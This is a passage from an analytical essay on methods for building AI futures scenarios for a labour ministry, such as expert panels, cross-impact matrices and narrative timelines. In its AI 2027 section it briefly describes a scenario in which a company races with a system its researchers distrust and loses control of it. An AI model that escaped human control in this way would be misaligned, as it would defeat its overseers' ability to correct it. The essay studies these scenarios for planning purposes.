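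The rule allows an official to describe a weakness without embarrassing her government, and an engineer to doubt his employer's timetable, but it also prevents readers from knowing who said what. In Ottawa, participants who discussed a stall in AI progress observed that security services might miss important changes because of institutional inertia. Readers cannot tell whether this was an intelligence officer's admission or the view of a company that sells AI to governments, which might be a sales pitch. Like the OECD's study, the summary gives no numbers, and attributes many views to "some" or "multiple" participants. Organisers can preserve some of this information by asking participants in advance to accept broad labels such as "official" or "industry", as long as each label covers several people, and by taking a show of hands on the main disputes.

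Attending a workshop also does not mean agreeing with its report. The Ottawa participants could comment on a draft, but the final version does not necessarily reflect all their views. They had also received the main uncertainties and scenarios beforehand in a background paper, so the mix of participants affected the discussion much more than it affected the choice of scenarios. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, includes a similar warning with its summary of a December 2024 workshop in Singapore. Some workshops are larger, such as the one-day workshop on AI in nuclear command systems described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 and Strategic Stability Risks and Opportunities* (2025), which more than 60 people attended.

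| Workshop | Participants | Stated make-up |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI, 2009 (Gruetzemacher and Paradice) | 13 | Researchers focused on human-level AI |
| AI security projects (*AI Security Priorities*) | 14 | Industry, government and civil society |
| Autonomous AI development (Clymer and colleagues) | 20 | Academia, industry, civil society and policymaking |
| AI safety testing (Concordia AI) | Over 20 | Researchers and professionals in AI technology and policy, from over six countries |
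| National security scenarios (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) | About 30 | Security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives |
| AI in nuclear command (Institute for Security and Technology) | Over 60 | Senior officials, technical experts and civil society |

These descriptions are mostly lists of sectors, and a person's sector is a poor guide to their beliefs. "Industry" could mean a company that builds frontier systems or a bank that buys them. Twenty people from academia, industry, civil society and government could all expect rapid acceleration, or all doubt it. The Ottawa list doesn't include trade unions, although participants there discussed mass job losses and expected workers to mobilise.

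A report on a scenario exercise would be much more useful if it gave the number of participants on each side of the main disputes, before and after the discussion. Readers also need to know how the organisers found people, how many on each side declined, who paid for the exercise and what interests participants declared. The report should include who wrote the scenarios and whether participants could correct the draft. It can provide all of this without naming anyone.

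### Why a panel is not a poll

Suppose that all 20 members of the ministry's panel estimate the probability that AI progress will accelerate rapidly by 2030. Everyone in one camp answers 60 per cent and everyone in the other answers 10 per cent. The panel's average then depends on how many people from each camp are in the room:

| People who answer 60% | People who answer 10% | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
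| 12 | 8 | 40% | 60% |
| 11 | 9 | 37.5% | 60% |
| 10 | 10 | 35% | 35% |
| 9 | 11 | 32.5% | 10% |
| 6 | 14 | 25% | 10% |

The rows differ only in how many participants come from each camp. With 12 people in the fast camp and eight in the slow one, the ministry could announce that its median expert puts the probability of rapid acceleration at 60 per cent, but with six and 14 it could announce 10 per cent. Near an even split, replacing two people can move the median from 60 to 10. The mean changes more gradually, by 2.5 points for each person replaced, but it doesn't match any participant's estimate in any row.

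Organisers who choose a panel for breadth deliberately give a minority view more seats than its share of the field, so that someone will argue for it well. The panel therefore can't be used to estimate what the field believes. To find out how common each view is, the ministry would need a survey. It would have to define the field, for example as everyone who published at the main machine learning conferences in the past two years, draw a random sample and follow up with people who don't reply. If the survey found that 30 per cent of the field belonged to the fast camp, the field's mean would be 25 per cent (0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 10), whatever the split on the panel.

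The two separate figures and the reasons behind them are more useful to the ministry than any average. The decision may not depend on which camp is right. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that governments should prepare for human-level AI even if the chance of it within five years were only 5 per cent, because the consequences would be so large. If the ministry takes the same view of a collapse in junior hiring, a 10 per cent chance is already enough to justify a contingency plan.

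### Domain experts and practised forecasters

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, summarises research in which subject experts were often poor forecasters in their own field. The combined predictions of many people were often more accurate. Superforecasters, the few people with outstanding forecasting records, consistently did better than the crowd, although skill in one field does not necessarily carry over to another.

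*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites findings that practised forecasters revise their estimates more often and in smaller steps than other people. They are also more likely to give estimates to the nearest percentage point, while most people prefer multiples of ten. Both camps on the ministry's panel preferred multiples of ten.

In AI, however, the forecasters' record is less impressive. Sarma and colleagues describe how the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition problems, the actual scores fell near the top of the range they had thought possible. Sarma and colleagues report that the superforecasters, recruited through the forecasting company Hypermind, were furthest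 off. The best calibrated forecasts came from the Metaculus crowd and from Steinhardt himself, who drew on his knowledge of machine learning. By the second year the machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

This is evidence for the value of domain knowledge, but it is limited. The experiment covered a few benchmarks during two years of unusually fast progress, when cautious forecasters were bound to score badly. They would have scored well if progress had stalled. Benchmark scores are also the part of the ministry's problem that machine learning researchers know best. The experiment provides no evidence that they can predict whether insurers will cover code that no person has checked.

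There is even less evidence for predictions over decades. Koessler and Schuett found only one study of the Delphi technique's long-term accuracy, which covered the mental health profession in the United States. Its participants correctly predicted whether 14 of 18 suggested developments would occur over 30 years.

It helps to include both researchers and forecasters because they are likely to make different mistakes. A forecaster looking at past scores may expect a benchmark to last for years, while a researcher may know that a new training method is about to solve it. A forecaster may notice that a researcher's scenario needs four events to happen in a row, which has only about a 41 per cent chance even if each event has an 80 per cent chance once the previous one has happened. Koessler and Schuett cite research suggesting that the accuracy of a Delphi panel may depend on both subject knowledge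 and forecasting skill, and they recommend that AI companies bring in outside forecasters with strong records. OpenAI did so before it released GPT-4, and the forecasters predicted that a later launch would reduce competitive pressure.

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament showed that mixing the groups doesn't necessarily produce agreement. The ministry could give four of its 20 places to practised forecasters and record their estimates separately. If some questions concern the next 12 months, the ministry will have some early evidence of which group to trust on each kind of question.

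## Building a set of contrasting scenarios

In one morning, a panel of 20 people can raise ten questions that could each go either way by 2030. The answers combine into 1,024 possible worlds, but the labour ministry can use only a handful of scenarios. Its organisers can narrow these down by keeping only the two most important uncertainties, by combining more factors and removing the contradictory combinations, or by scoring how the factors influence one another.

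### Two axes and four scenarios

The **two-axis method** is the simplest of the three. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) observe in *Polyscene* that workshops often pick the two factors they consider most uncertain and combine them into four scenario themes. Participants first list the factors that could affect the decision and rate each one for importance and uncertainty. Factors that are important but fairly certain go into every scenario. The two that rate highest on both become the axes. Participants then describe the two ends of each axis, cross the axes to get four combinations, and write a story for each that explains how the world got there from the baseline.

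The ministry might vary its scenarios by how long a software project AI systems can finish alone, and by whether firms use the resulting code without a person checking it.

| | Firms check all AI code | Firms use unchecked AI code |
|---|---|---|
| **AI finishes week-long projects** | Juniors keep their jobs and use AI as a tool | Firms cut junior posts and later find faults that nobody on the staff can repair |
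| **AI finishes month-long projects** | Juniors become checkers | Junior hiring collapses |

A group can do this in a day, and a busy official can remember four scenarios, but every other uncertainty gets little attention. Wack's disappointing first trial at Shell had this form.

The method also fails when the axes are not independent. Suppose the ministry had crossed AI capability with the number of firms that use AI. The panel thinks slow and fast progress are equally likely, and expects high use to accompany fast progress, and low use to accompany slow progress, nine times out of ten. Those two corners then have a 45 per cent chance each, and the other two have 5 per cent each. The ministry would have four scenarios, but most of the probability would lie on a single scale from little AI to a lot of AI. Organisers can check for this by asking participants whether the answer on one axis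 would change what they expect on the other. If it would change their expectations a lot, organisers can replace one axis with a less closely related factor, such as insurers' rules. They should still examine the unlikely corners before discarding them, because the training budget may do worst in one of those.

### Combining more than two factors

**Morphological analysis** lists the possible states of each factor, forms every combination and discards the inconsistent ones. The ministry could begin with five factors and three states for each.

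| Factor | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest software project AI can finish alone | A day | A week | A month |
| Insurance for unchecked AI code | None | Low-risk software only | Full |
| Firms' use of unchecked AI code | Rare | Common for small jobs | Standard |
| Investment in AI development | Collapses in 2027 | Stays level | Keeps growing |
| Demand for new software | Falls | Stays level | Grows |

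Each combination takes one state from every row, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 of them. The panel might decide that firms can't make unchecked code their standard practice if no insurer will cover it. This pair of states occurs in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, because the other three factors can still vary. Removing these leaves 216.

Next, the panel might rule out pairing month-long AI projects with an investment collapse in 2027. This pair also occurs in 27 combinations, but the first exclusion already removed three of them, one for each level of demand. The second exclusion therefore removes 24 more, leaving 192.

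Judging pairs takes much less work than judging whole combinations. Five factors form ten pairs, and each pair of factors has nine pairs of states, so the panel makes 90 judgements instead of reading all 243 combinations. With ten factors, it would make 405 judgements instead of reading 59,049 combinations. However, some contradictions appear only when three states are combined. Capable AI, full insurance and rare use are acceptable two at a time, but a scenario with all three needs an explanation of why firms still rarely use AI.

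The first exclusion is close to a contradiction, but the second is weaker because it rests on a guess about how far better algorithms could advance AI without new money. A panel that treats the second as a contradiction may rule out a future that could happen. The 192 combinations are still far too many, so somebody has to choose among them.

### Scoring how the factors influence one another

**Cross-impact balance**, which Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, removes many more combinations. Experts score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 to +3. To test a combination, an analyst adds up the scores that each possible state of each factor receives from the other factors' states in that combination. The combination is self-consistent if every factor is in its highest-scoring state, with ties allowed. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical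 Scenarios and Decision Guidance* gives the total for state *l* of factor *j* as θ(*j*, *l*) = Σ C(*i*→*j*)(*zᵢ*, *l*), summed over every other factor *i*, where *zᵢ* is the state of factor *i* in the combination and C is the experts' score.

A small example with three factors, each with two states, can be solved by hand. The factors are AI progress, the security of AI systems, and how much firms use them. Most of the directions of influence come from the UK Government's scenario report of June 2026. Firms tend to use AI more when it is more capable and more secure, and safety measures tend to lag behind capability. Wider use also funds development. The sizes of the scores are illustrative.

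| Influence of the row on the column | Progress slow | Progress fast | Security weak | Security strong | Use low | Use high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Progress slow** | | | −2 | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| **Progress fast** | | | +2 | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| **Security weak** | 0 | 0 | | | +1 | −1 |
| **Security strong** | 0 | 0 | | | −1 | +1 |
| **Use low** | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | | |
| **Use high** | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | | |

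Most people would probably like a future with fast progress, strong security and high use. High use gives fast progress +1 and slow progress −1, so progress is in the right state. But fast progress gives weak security +2 and strong security −2, so security is in the wrong state and the combination fails.

With weak security instead, progress and security both pass. High use receives +2 from fast progress and −1 from weak security, a total of +1. Low use receives −2 and +1, a total of −1. High use has the higher total, so the combination is self-consistent. The only other self-consistent combination is slow progress with strong security and low use. Of the remaining six, four fail because progress and use don't match, and two fail because security is in the wrong state.

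The result depends heavily on which factors the panel includes. If the panel adds a fourth factor, whether countries agree on safety standards, it might score an agreement +3 for strong security and −3 for weak security. No other factor in the table influences whether countries agree. The combination of fast progress, strong security and high use is then self-consistent as long as they do agree, because +3 outweighs −2.

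The result also depends on the scores. If the panel raises the influence of security on use from 1 to 3 in the original table, no combination passes. Secure systems attract users, whose money speeds up progress. Progress then outruns security, firms pull back, progress slows and security recovers, after which the cycle starts again. This cycle might be a useful scenario in its own right, but changing one score has reduced the number of stable futures from two to none. Organisers should therefore vary the scores they are least sure of before they rely on the result. They also need to check that each surviving combination works as a story, since states that fit the scores can still be hard to justify together.

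### How the Centre for Future Generations reached ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European policy research organisation, worked on its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025. CFG began with 25 factors that could change major decisions, such as where to direct billions in AI investment. It kept nine, which it wanted to be as causally independent as possible, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One is whether AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold. Another is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have agreed on binding limits to AI development. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers.

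CFG left job losses out of its final nine questions because it considered them largely a consequence of how autonomous AI systems become, which the question about AI research already partly covers. Leaving them out is reasonable for a study of strategic rivalry and catastrophic risk, but not for the ministry, which wants to know about job losses.

The team then looked for pairs and triplets of answers to rule out. For example, it excluded an escalating race between the US and China without automated AI research, because it thought governments would not make AI such a high security priority without the gains from that research. The four rules that CFG describes would leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The team sorted the remaining combinations into about ten archetypes, a number it had expected from the start to suit its readers. The narrowing therefore depended at least as much on judgement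 about which stories were worth telling as on logic.

Such rules are easy to get wrong. CFG's list of factors defines a narrow American lead over China as less than one year, but its explanation of one exclusion describes the same factor as a lead of at least a year. CFG also says it left out worlds where powerful open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, are not misused on a large scale. But the printed rule excludes worlds that combine powerful open models with inadequate guardrails against misuse, which are the ones CFG wanted to keep. These are probably slips in the write-up, since misuse of an open model drives one of the published endings, which the printed rule would have excluded.

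Twenty outside experts, none directly affiliated with industry, commented on the drafts. The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but some experts thought a long stand-off between several powers was more likely, so the final version includes both endings.

CFG's *The future of AI* uses nine factors to build five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, each with two endings. It introduces them through only two variables, whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or several competitors control advanced AI, so the set readers see is close to a two-axis one.

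Plateau, for example, has two endings. Data and investment run short, and by late 2026 progress has levelled off. In 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, stakes its future on a training run five times larger than any public model's. In one ending the run disappoints, AI shares fall, and people gradually get used to cheap and modest AI tools. In the other it succeeds, and within four months a competitor releases an open-weight model of similar ability. By December a group of researchers has removed that model's safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows. The ministry could use the same plan for both endings until the training run finishes, but if it classes Plateau as "slow progress" because of its name, it will overlook the second ending.

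To make the scenarios easier to compare, CFG assigned each one a growth rate for the computing power of the largest training run. The rates start at 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off, and fall over time. CFG derived these estimates mainly from the stories, so they help describe the scenarios but are not independent evidence for them.

### The two British sets

The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has built two sets of five scenarios for 2030. It developed one set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. GO-Science grouped 27 smaller uncertainties into five: capability, access, safety, use and international cooperation. It described two extreme outcomes for each, giving 32 combinations. Testing every outcome against every other reduced these to 13, and experts voted to help identify the final five. GO-Science admitted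 that the two-way split was unrealistic, but used it to keep the number of combinations manageable and restored the detail when it wrote the stories.

The UK Government's update of June 2026 keeps all five uncertainties and adds a sixth, labour displacement. This used to be part of "use", but the update separates the two to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how AI affects jobs. Limits on computing power and data moved from "access" to "capability", because they influence capability more directly. Both changes responded to comments from reviewers. "Safety" became "security", which now includes malicious use, previously part of "use". Cooperation on climate change and the public's say in how AI is used no longer have their own headings.

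The office scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty, and a high score for displacement means many lost jobs.

| 2026 scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation | Closest scenario in the first set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | AI Disappoints |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | AI "Wild West" |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | None |
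| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | AI Disrupts the Workforce |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge |

The scores in the two sets are not comparable because the endpoints of the scales changed. The lowest capability score in the first set meant systems that respond to prompts and work under human oversight, but in the second it means systems that automate many digital tasks and are substantially more capable than those of 2026. The second report also gives two different scores for access in Slow Burn, 2 in an annex and 3 in the scenario itself.

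Some revisions corrected weaknesses in the scenarios. AI Disrupts the Workforce had combined large job losses with a score of only 3 for AI use. The office raised the score to 5 in Transformation Economy, because many firms would have to adopt AI before so many people lost their jobs. It might have caught the problem the first time with a cross-impact matrix.

Other revisions made the set less varied. One scenario from the first set, Unpredictable Advanced AI, scored 5 for capability and access but only 2 for use. The office merged it into Take-Off because it overlapped with Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge. The two shared a theme, but their scores for access, safety and use were far apart. After the merger, no scenario combines very capable AI with either open access or low use. In the three 2026 scenarios where capability is 3 or more, adoption is at least 4. The report acknowledges that the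 scenarios generally assume that capability drives adoption, and that law, culture or organisational habits could prevent it. The ministry would have to write its own scenario for the missing low-use case, in which insurers refuse to cover unchecked code and firms keep hiring juniors.

Slow Burn and Take-Off resemble the two combinations that survived in the worked example, and Augmented Growth resembles the combination that became possible once countries agreed on standards. GO-Science deliberately left largely favourable futures like this one out of its first set, because most of the experts it consulted believed that a good outcome would require government action, and the scenarios had to exclude British policy so that officials could test policies against them. GO-Science added Augmented Growth in 2026 to balance risks and opportunities.

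### The tempting middle and the missing extremes

A set with a slow, a medium and a fast scenario can lead readers to take the medium one as the prediction. Neither CFG nor GO-Science gives probabilities, so readers supply their own. A scenario called "progress continues" may not be the safe choice it sounds like, since AI had already outpaced the OECD's scenario of that name in software by the spring of 2026.

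An even number of scenarios removes the exact middle, but readers can still settle on the one that looks most familiar. The second British set guards against this better by placing two scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, under "continued" progress, the middle trajectory. Overall unemployment stays stable in the first, while only half of the workers AI replaces find new jobs in the second, so an official who expects the middle trajectory still has to plan for both.

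The panel tends to drop extremes earlier, when it strikes out combinations. CFG discarded combinations that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, often for more than one of these reasons. The three reasons deserve different treatment. The panel loses nothing by dropping an inconsistent combination, because it can't happen as described, but an irrelevant one may become relevant to another reader. CFG thought powerful open models without large-scale misuse were plausible, but left them out because misuse mattered more to policymakers and the number of scenarios had to stay small. A ministry studying whether free AI tools would help small firms hire would need the omitted scenario.

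"Implausible" is the most dangerous label, because the panel often applies it to things it merely doesn't expect. CFG's rule about the arms race is an example. Governments could start a race because they expect AI research automation, long before anyone achieves it, and the UK Government's report describes arms-race dynamics as already visible.

A scenario set can also leave out the slow extreme. In both of the slow British scenarios for 2030, progress slows only after 2028. A ministry that cuts training places in 2027 because it expects junior jobs to disappear would be badly placed if AI stopped improving that same year. Its set needs a scenario with an early stall, even if the panel puts the chance at 5 per cent. The organisers can avoid losing such cases by recording why they excluded each combination and asking one participant to argue for the most important one they discarded. If that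 participant can tell a coherent story in a few minutes, the combination goes back on the list.

### Simulated panels and automated generation

Most of these procedures take more time than a panel can spare. A full cross-impact matrix for 15 factors with three states each has 1,890 scores. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, an April 2026 paper that has not been peer reviewed, uses a language model instead. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview plays five experts on Germany's energy transition. Under their instructions, the simulated experts must criticise one another and not agree too quickly, but must settle on one answer to each question. They choose the 15 factors, fill in the matrix and rate their confidence in every score. A program then simulates 10,000 paths to 2050, varying each score more widely where confidence is low. Ten simulated stakeholders,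 from industry to environmental groups, compare four of the paths and select one.

The approach is expected to produce a new set of scenarios in days instead of months. It also leaves a more complete record than most human workshops do, with more than 250,000 words of transcripts kept so that others can trace each decision.

The main test makes random changes to the matrix and counts how often a scenario remains self-consistent. This is a sensible check for the problem in the worked example, where one revised judgement eliminated every scenario. It can't show whether the scores are right, because the random changes are centred on the model's own answers. If the model overestimates how readily the public accepts new power lines, most of the 10,000 paths will contain the same error. The paper reports no comparison with human experts or real events. Agreement among the five experts is also little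 evidence that the scores are right, since a single model produced all of them. The paper mentions that different models could play the experts, but models trained on similar text may still make similar mistakes.

Some features of the chosen path are easy to mistake for findings. It reaches net-zero emissions, but the simulated stakeholders were instructed to prefer paths that do. Climate policy tightens in 2045, but that change came from a random draw that the experts had allowed for. A reader of the narrative could easily think the panel had reasons to expect it that year.

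Abdelwahed and colleagues built Polyscene, a program that generates scenarios using automated planning, a branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions. They chose this approach partly because studies have found that stories by language models read smoothly but often contradict themselves. An analyst defines the actors, their goals, the possible events, and what must be true before each event. The program then searches all sequences up to a set length and keeps one for each distinct outcome. Morphological analysis and cross-impact balance, by contrast, identify an end state but not the events that lead to it, so someone has to work those out separately.

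The paper applies the program to a simplified version of Shell's position in 1972, with two drivers: whether the oil producers stay united and whether war breaks out in the Middle East. With at most three events, 14 sequences are possible, including one in which nothing happens. The program rejects many of these because an event in them has no consequences, such as a war to which nobody responds, and others because they leave the oil importers no better or worse off. It also rejects any scenario that ends in the conventional expectation, here a united cartel in a peaceful region, which keeps a tempting middle scenario out of the set. Two scenarios remain. In one, war leads to an embargo, and in the other, the producers fall out and growth continues.

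Another test compares Polyscene's scenarios with real events. The program was given the relations among six countries on 1 January 2021 and was allowed up to five events. Its eight scenarios put five of the 15 possible pairs of countries at war, including all three pairs that went to war by January 2026. Five pairs picked at random would have had about a 2 per cent chance of including all three. For shipping routes, the scenarios include the blockage of the Suez Canal in March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea from December 2023, but they miss the factory stoppages of January 2024.

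This is better evidence than most scenario methods can offer, but random picking is a low standard. Anyone who followed the news in 2021 could have named some of the likelier wars. The shipping sets contain only three outcomes each, such as a closed route, diverted ships or both, which cover most of what can go wrong with a route. The starting data date from 2021, but the paper was written after these wars and disruptions, so hindsight may have influenced the choice of countries and events. A stronger test would fix the countries, rules and scenarios now and compare the scenarios with what has happened by 2031.

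The ministry still has 192 combinations, so a language model may be more useful for challenging the panel's exclusions than for generating more scenarios. The organisers could give the model every combination the panel struck out and ask for the most convincing account of how each might happen. The panel could then decide which accounts are plausible.

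## Tracing one path in detail, in writing and in role-play

An author can work out how the world could reach one of the ministry's 192 combinations by starting from the baseline and writing the future one period at a time. For each period, say six months, the author decides what AI systems can do and what each government and company knows, wants and does. The next period starts from the resulting situation. Where a decision could go either way, the author can write both continuations, which creates a **branch**.

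Suppose that in the first half of 2027 AI systems finish week-long software projects, and firms have junior programmers check the code. In the second half, an insurer that covers unchecked code has to pay for a large failure at a hospital. If it then withdraws the cover, other insurers probably follow, and juniors keep their checking jobs through 2028. If it doubles its prices instead, large firms pay and stop hiring juniors, while small firms can't afford the cover and keep hiring them. The ministry's five factors did not include the size of a firm. The scenario's author didn't notice that size matters until they had to say who would pay the higher price.

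### From a two-day workshop to *AI 2027*

In June 2021 AI Impacts, a small research group that tries to forecast AI, held an online workshop for writing such histories, organised by Daniel Kokotajlo and Katja Grace. The announcement, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)* (2021), asked participants to write plausible future histories, or "vignettes", criticise the implausible parts of one another's, then revise them and repeat the process. Participants needed no literary talent, and could come just to criticise. For example, an author who had twenty nations promise not to build a certain kind of AI could expect readers to ask why and how they would do that.

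Kokotajlo recalls in an interview with Sun (2025), *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, that participants understood the task very differently. Some wrote a timeline with dates, starting from the present. Others wrote about a day in the life of a character in 2035, which lets an author skip explaining how the world got there. *[Your name]’s AGI scenario*, a template for a similar exercise, tries to prevent this by asking for the author's best guess at how artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive work, arrives in a particular year and what happens next. It rules out writing to entertain or to prove a point.

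Kokotajlo's own vignette grew into *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post that took him about two months of half-time work. He and his later co-authors say it got many things wrong but correctly predicted, more than a year before ChatGPT, US restrictions on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Writing year by year also raised questions he hadn't planned to ask. For example, once everyone talked to chatbots, people would ask the chatbots about their feelings, so he had to decide what companies would train them to answer. He guessed that companies would make their chatbots dull, and that customers would then complain and demand more personality.

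In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used the same method on a much larger scale. Kokotajlo estimated that it took five people more than half a year of full-time work. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next, and so on until they reached an ending, after which they threw the draft away and started again.

If an author reaches 2027 and finds that the story needs a huge data centre, redrafting lets them go back and have someone start building it in 2025. But an author who knows the ending may also change early events to fit it without noticing. The team says it wasn't aiming for any particular ending. Publishing the discarded draft alongside the final one would let readers see which early events changed and judge whether the reasons were good.

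The team based its drafts partly on numerical forecasts of computing power, of when particular capabilities would arrive, and of how fast progress would then become. In the story, a company called OpenBrain trains a system with 4 × 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, 200 times the 2 × 10²⁵ used for GPT-4, while its competitors are three to nine months behind. The team also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the leaders involved, and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. Most of the comments came in one round at the end of December 2024.

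The games helped most with the events of 2027, where past trends are least useful. When the writers reached that year, they paused to play several games and look for ideas in what happened. In one game, players had their advanced AI systems design a reliable lie detector. The US and China could then question each other's leaders every day about whether anyone was breaking a treaty, which made a treaty much easier to trust. The president also used the device to test his own officials' loyalty, and the results set off a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo told Sun that nobody on the team had thought of this before. The writers considered using a whole game as their story but decided to write their own.

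The political forecasts have a much weaker basis than the computing forecasts. An early draft had California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, becoming law. It didn't, and the published version has essentially no meaningful regulation. The team asked people in Washington what they expected from the 2028 presidential election, found that nobody knew, and chose Vice President Vance as the winner as its best guess. Kokotajlo says readers shouldn't make much of that choice. But the narrative describes the election as confidently as the data centres, in prose that the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote to make it more engaging. Authors can help readers by marking each important event as an extrapolation, an expert's judgement or a guess needed for the plot.

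Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote an ending in which OpenBrain keeps racing against its Chinese competitor with a system that its own researchers have reason to distrust, and loses control of it. They then wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, so they wrote a branch in which the company slows down, which took several rounds of revision. They arrived at the first ending by asking what would happen next, and at the second partly by asking how things could go better. Presenting the two endings side by side therefore doesn't imply that they are equally likely.

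### Starting from the outcome in *AI 2040*

In 2025 Kokotajlo planned to publish the team's policy recommendations as a further branch of *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project instead published them in July 2026 as a separate scenario, *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A". In this scenario, decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction, but as plausible enough to aim for. Kokotajlo repeated the point in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on Alexander's blog, calls the plan a wish list.

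*AI 2040* is thus a normative scenario. It has much the same form as *AI 2027*, with dated events that follow from one another, but it needs a different kind of criticism. Arguing that the US and China will probably never reach such a deal does not refute it, since *AI 2040* doesn't claim that they will. A critic would have to show that some step is impossible, that it would not have the expected effect, or that another route to the same goal is easier.

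One reader's comment on the announcement argues that the plan assumes political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's way of thinking by 2028, and that it leaves out the possibility of the US government taking over the AI companies. The reader argues that if voters dislike the companies and Congress fears their power, a candidate could easily promise a takeover, and doubts that a government serious enough to make a deal with China would leave superintelligence in private hands. The objection is to a missing branch, which is often easier to spot than a wrong event. *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026) describes the work as halfway between science fiction and a draft treaty, and says the real future will probably be harder for people to understand and relate to than the story suggests.

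The plan also includes a forecast that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the deal. If it would actually arrive in 2028, the negotiators have two fewer years. A ministry working back from its own goal, such as a comparable job for every displaced programmer within a year, also depends on a forecast. It needs an exploratory scenario to estimate how many programmers will lose their jobs and when.

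### Ten likely steps and an unlikely story

If the ministry's fastest scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening once all the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11 per cent.

| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
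| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

A ten-step story has an even chance of happening only if each step is about 93 per cent likely. Few people would be that confident about one insurer's decision in 2028, let alone ten such decisions.

Adding a detail can make a story feel more probable, even though it can never make it more probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination, and asked students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85 per cent chose the second answer, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

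Another of their experiments is closer to scenario work. At a forecasting congress in 1982, they asked one group of participants, most of them professional analysts, how likely the US and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then break off relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14 per cent and the second group's was 0.47 per cent, even though a break could also have happened without an invasion. The invasion made the break easier to imagine by supplying a reason for it, and a period-by-period scenario supplies a reason for every event it describes.

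Some psychologists have objected that people may take "bank teller" in the Linda question to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, which would make their answer sensible. This doesn't explain the forecasting experiment, since nobody saw both versions of the question. Tversky and Kahneman also found that fewer people made the mistake when asked to count cases, such as how many of 100 men have had a heart attack and how many are both over 55 and have had one. Organisers can likewise ask the panel in how many of 100 possible futures all ten steps happen, and then in how many juniors lose their jobs by any route, instead of asking how likely the fast scenario is.

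When Sun raised the multiplication problem, Kokotajlo agreed that each added claim makes the scenario less likely and that the chance of events unfolding exactly as written is extremely small. Some readers of *AI 2027* still thought its authors were more confident than they were. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later. The two statements are compatible. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 15 per cent chance, all earlier years together 10 per cent and no later year more than 12, then 2027 is the most likely year, but the forecaster still sees a 75 per cent chance that AGI comes later.

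### When one path can stand for many

Kokotajlo defends *AI 2027* as one path in a branching tree, and says that what actually happens will broadly resemble it even though the details differ. Whether this defence works depends on how the reader wants to use the scenario.

Seven of the ministry's ten steps might be incidental, such as which company leads, who wins an election or which hospital's software fails. The other three affect junior hiring: AI systems finish month-long projects, insurers cover unchecked code, and large firms act on it. If each of these three still has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, however the incidental steps turn out, the chance of a collapse in junior hiring is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent. The full story still has only an 11 per cent chance, but for the ministry's purposes it represents all the futures in which those three steps happen.

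The defence fails when an essential step is doubtful and no other step could replace it. Much of the speed in *AI 2027* comes from AI research automation. If AI systems speed up research only slightly, changing the names, dates and election results will not make the fast trajectory plausible. A step that looks incidental to the author can also be essential. The choice of president, for example, could determine whether the government lets the companies race or takes them over.

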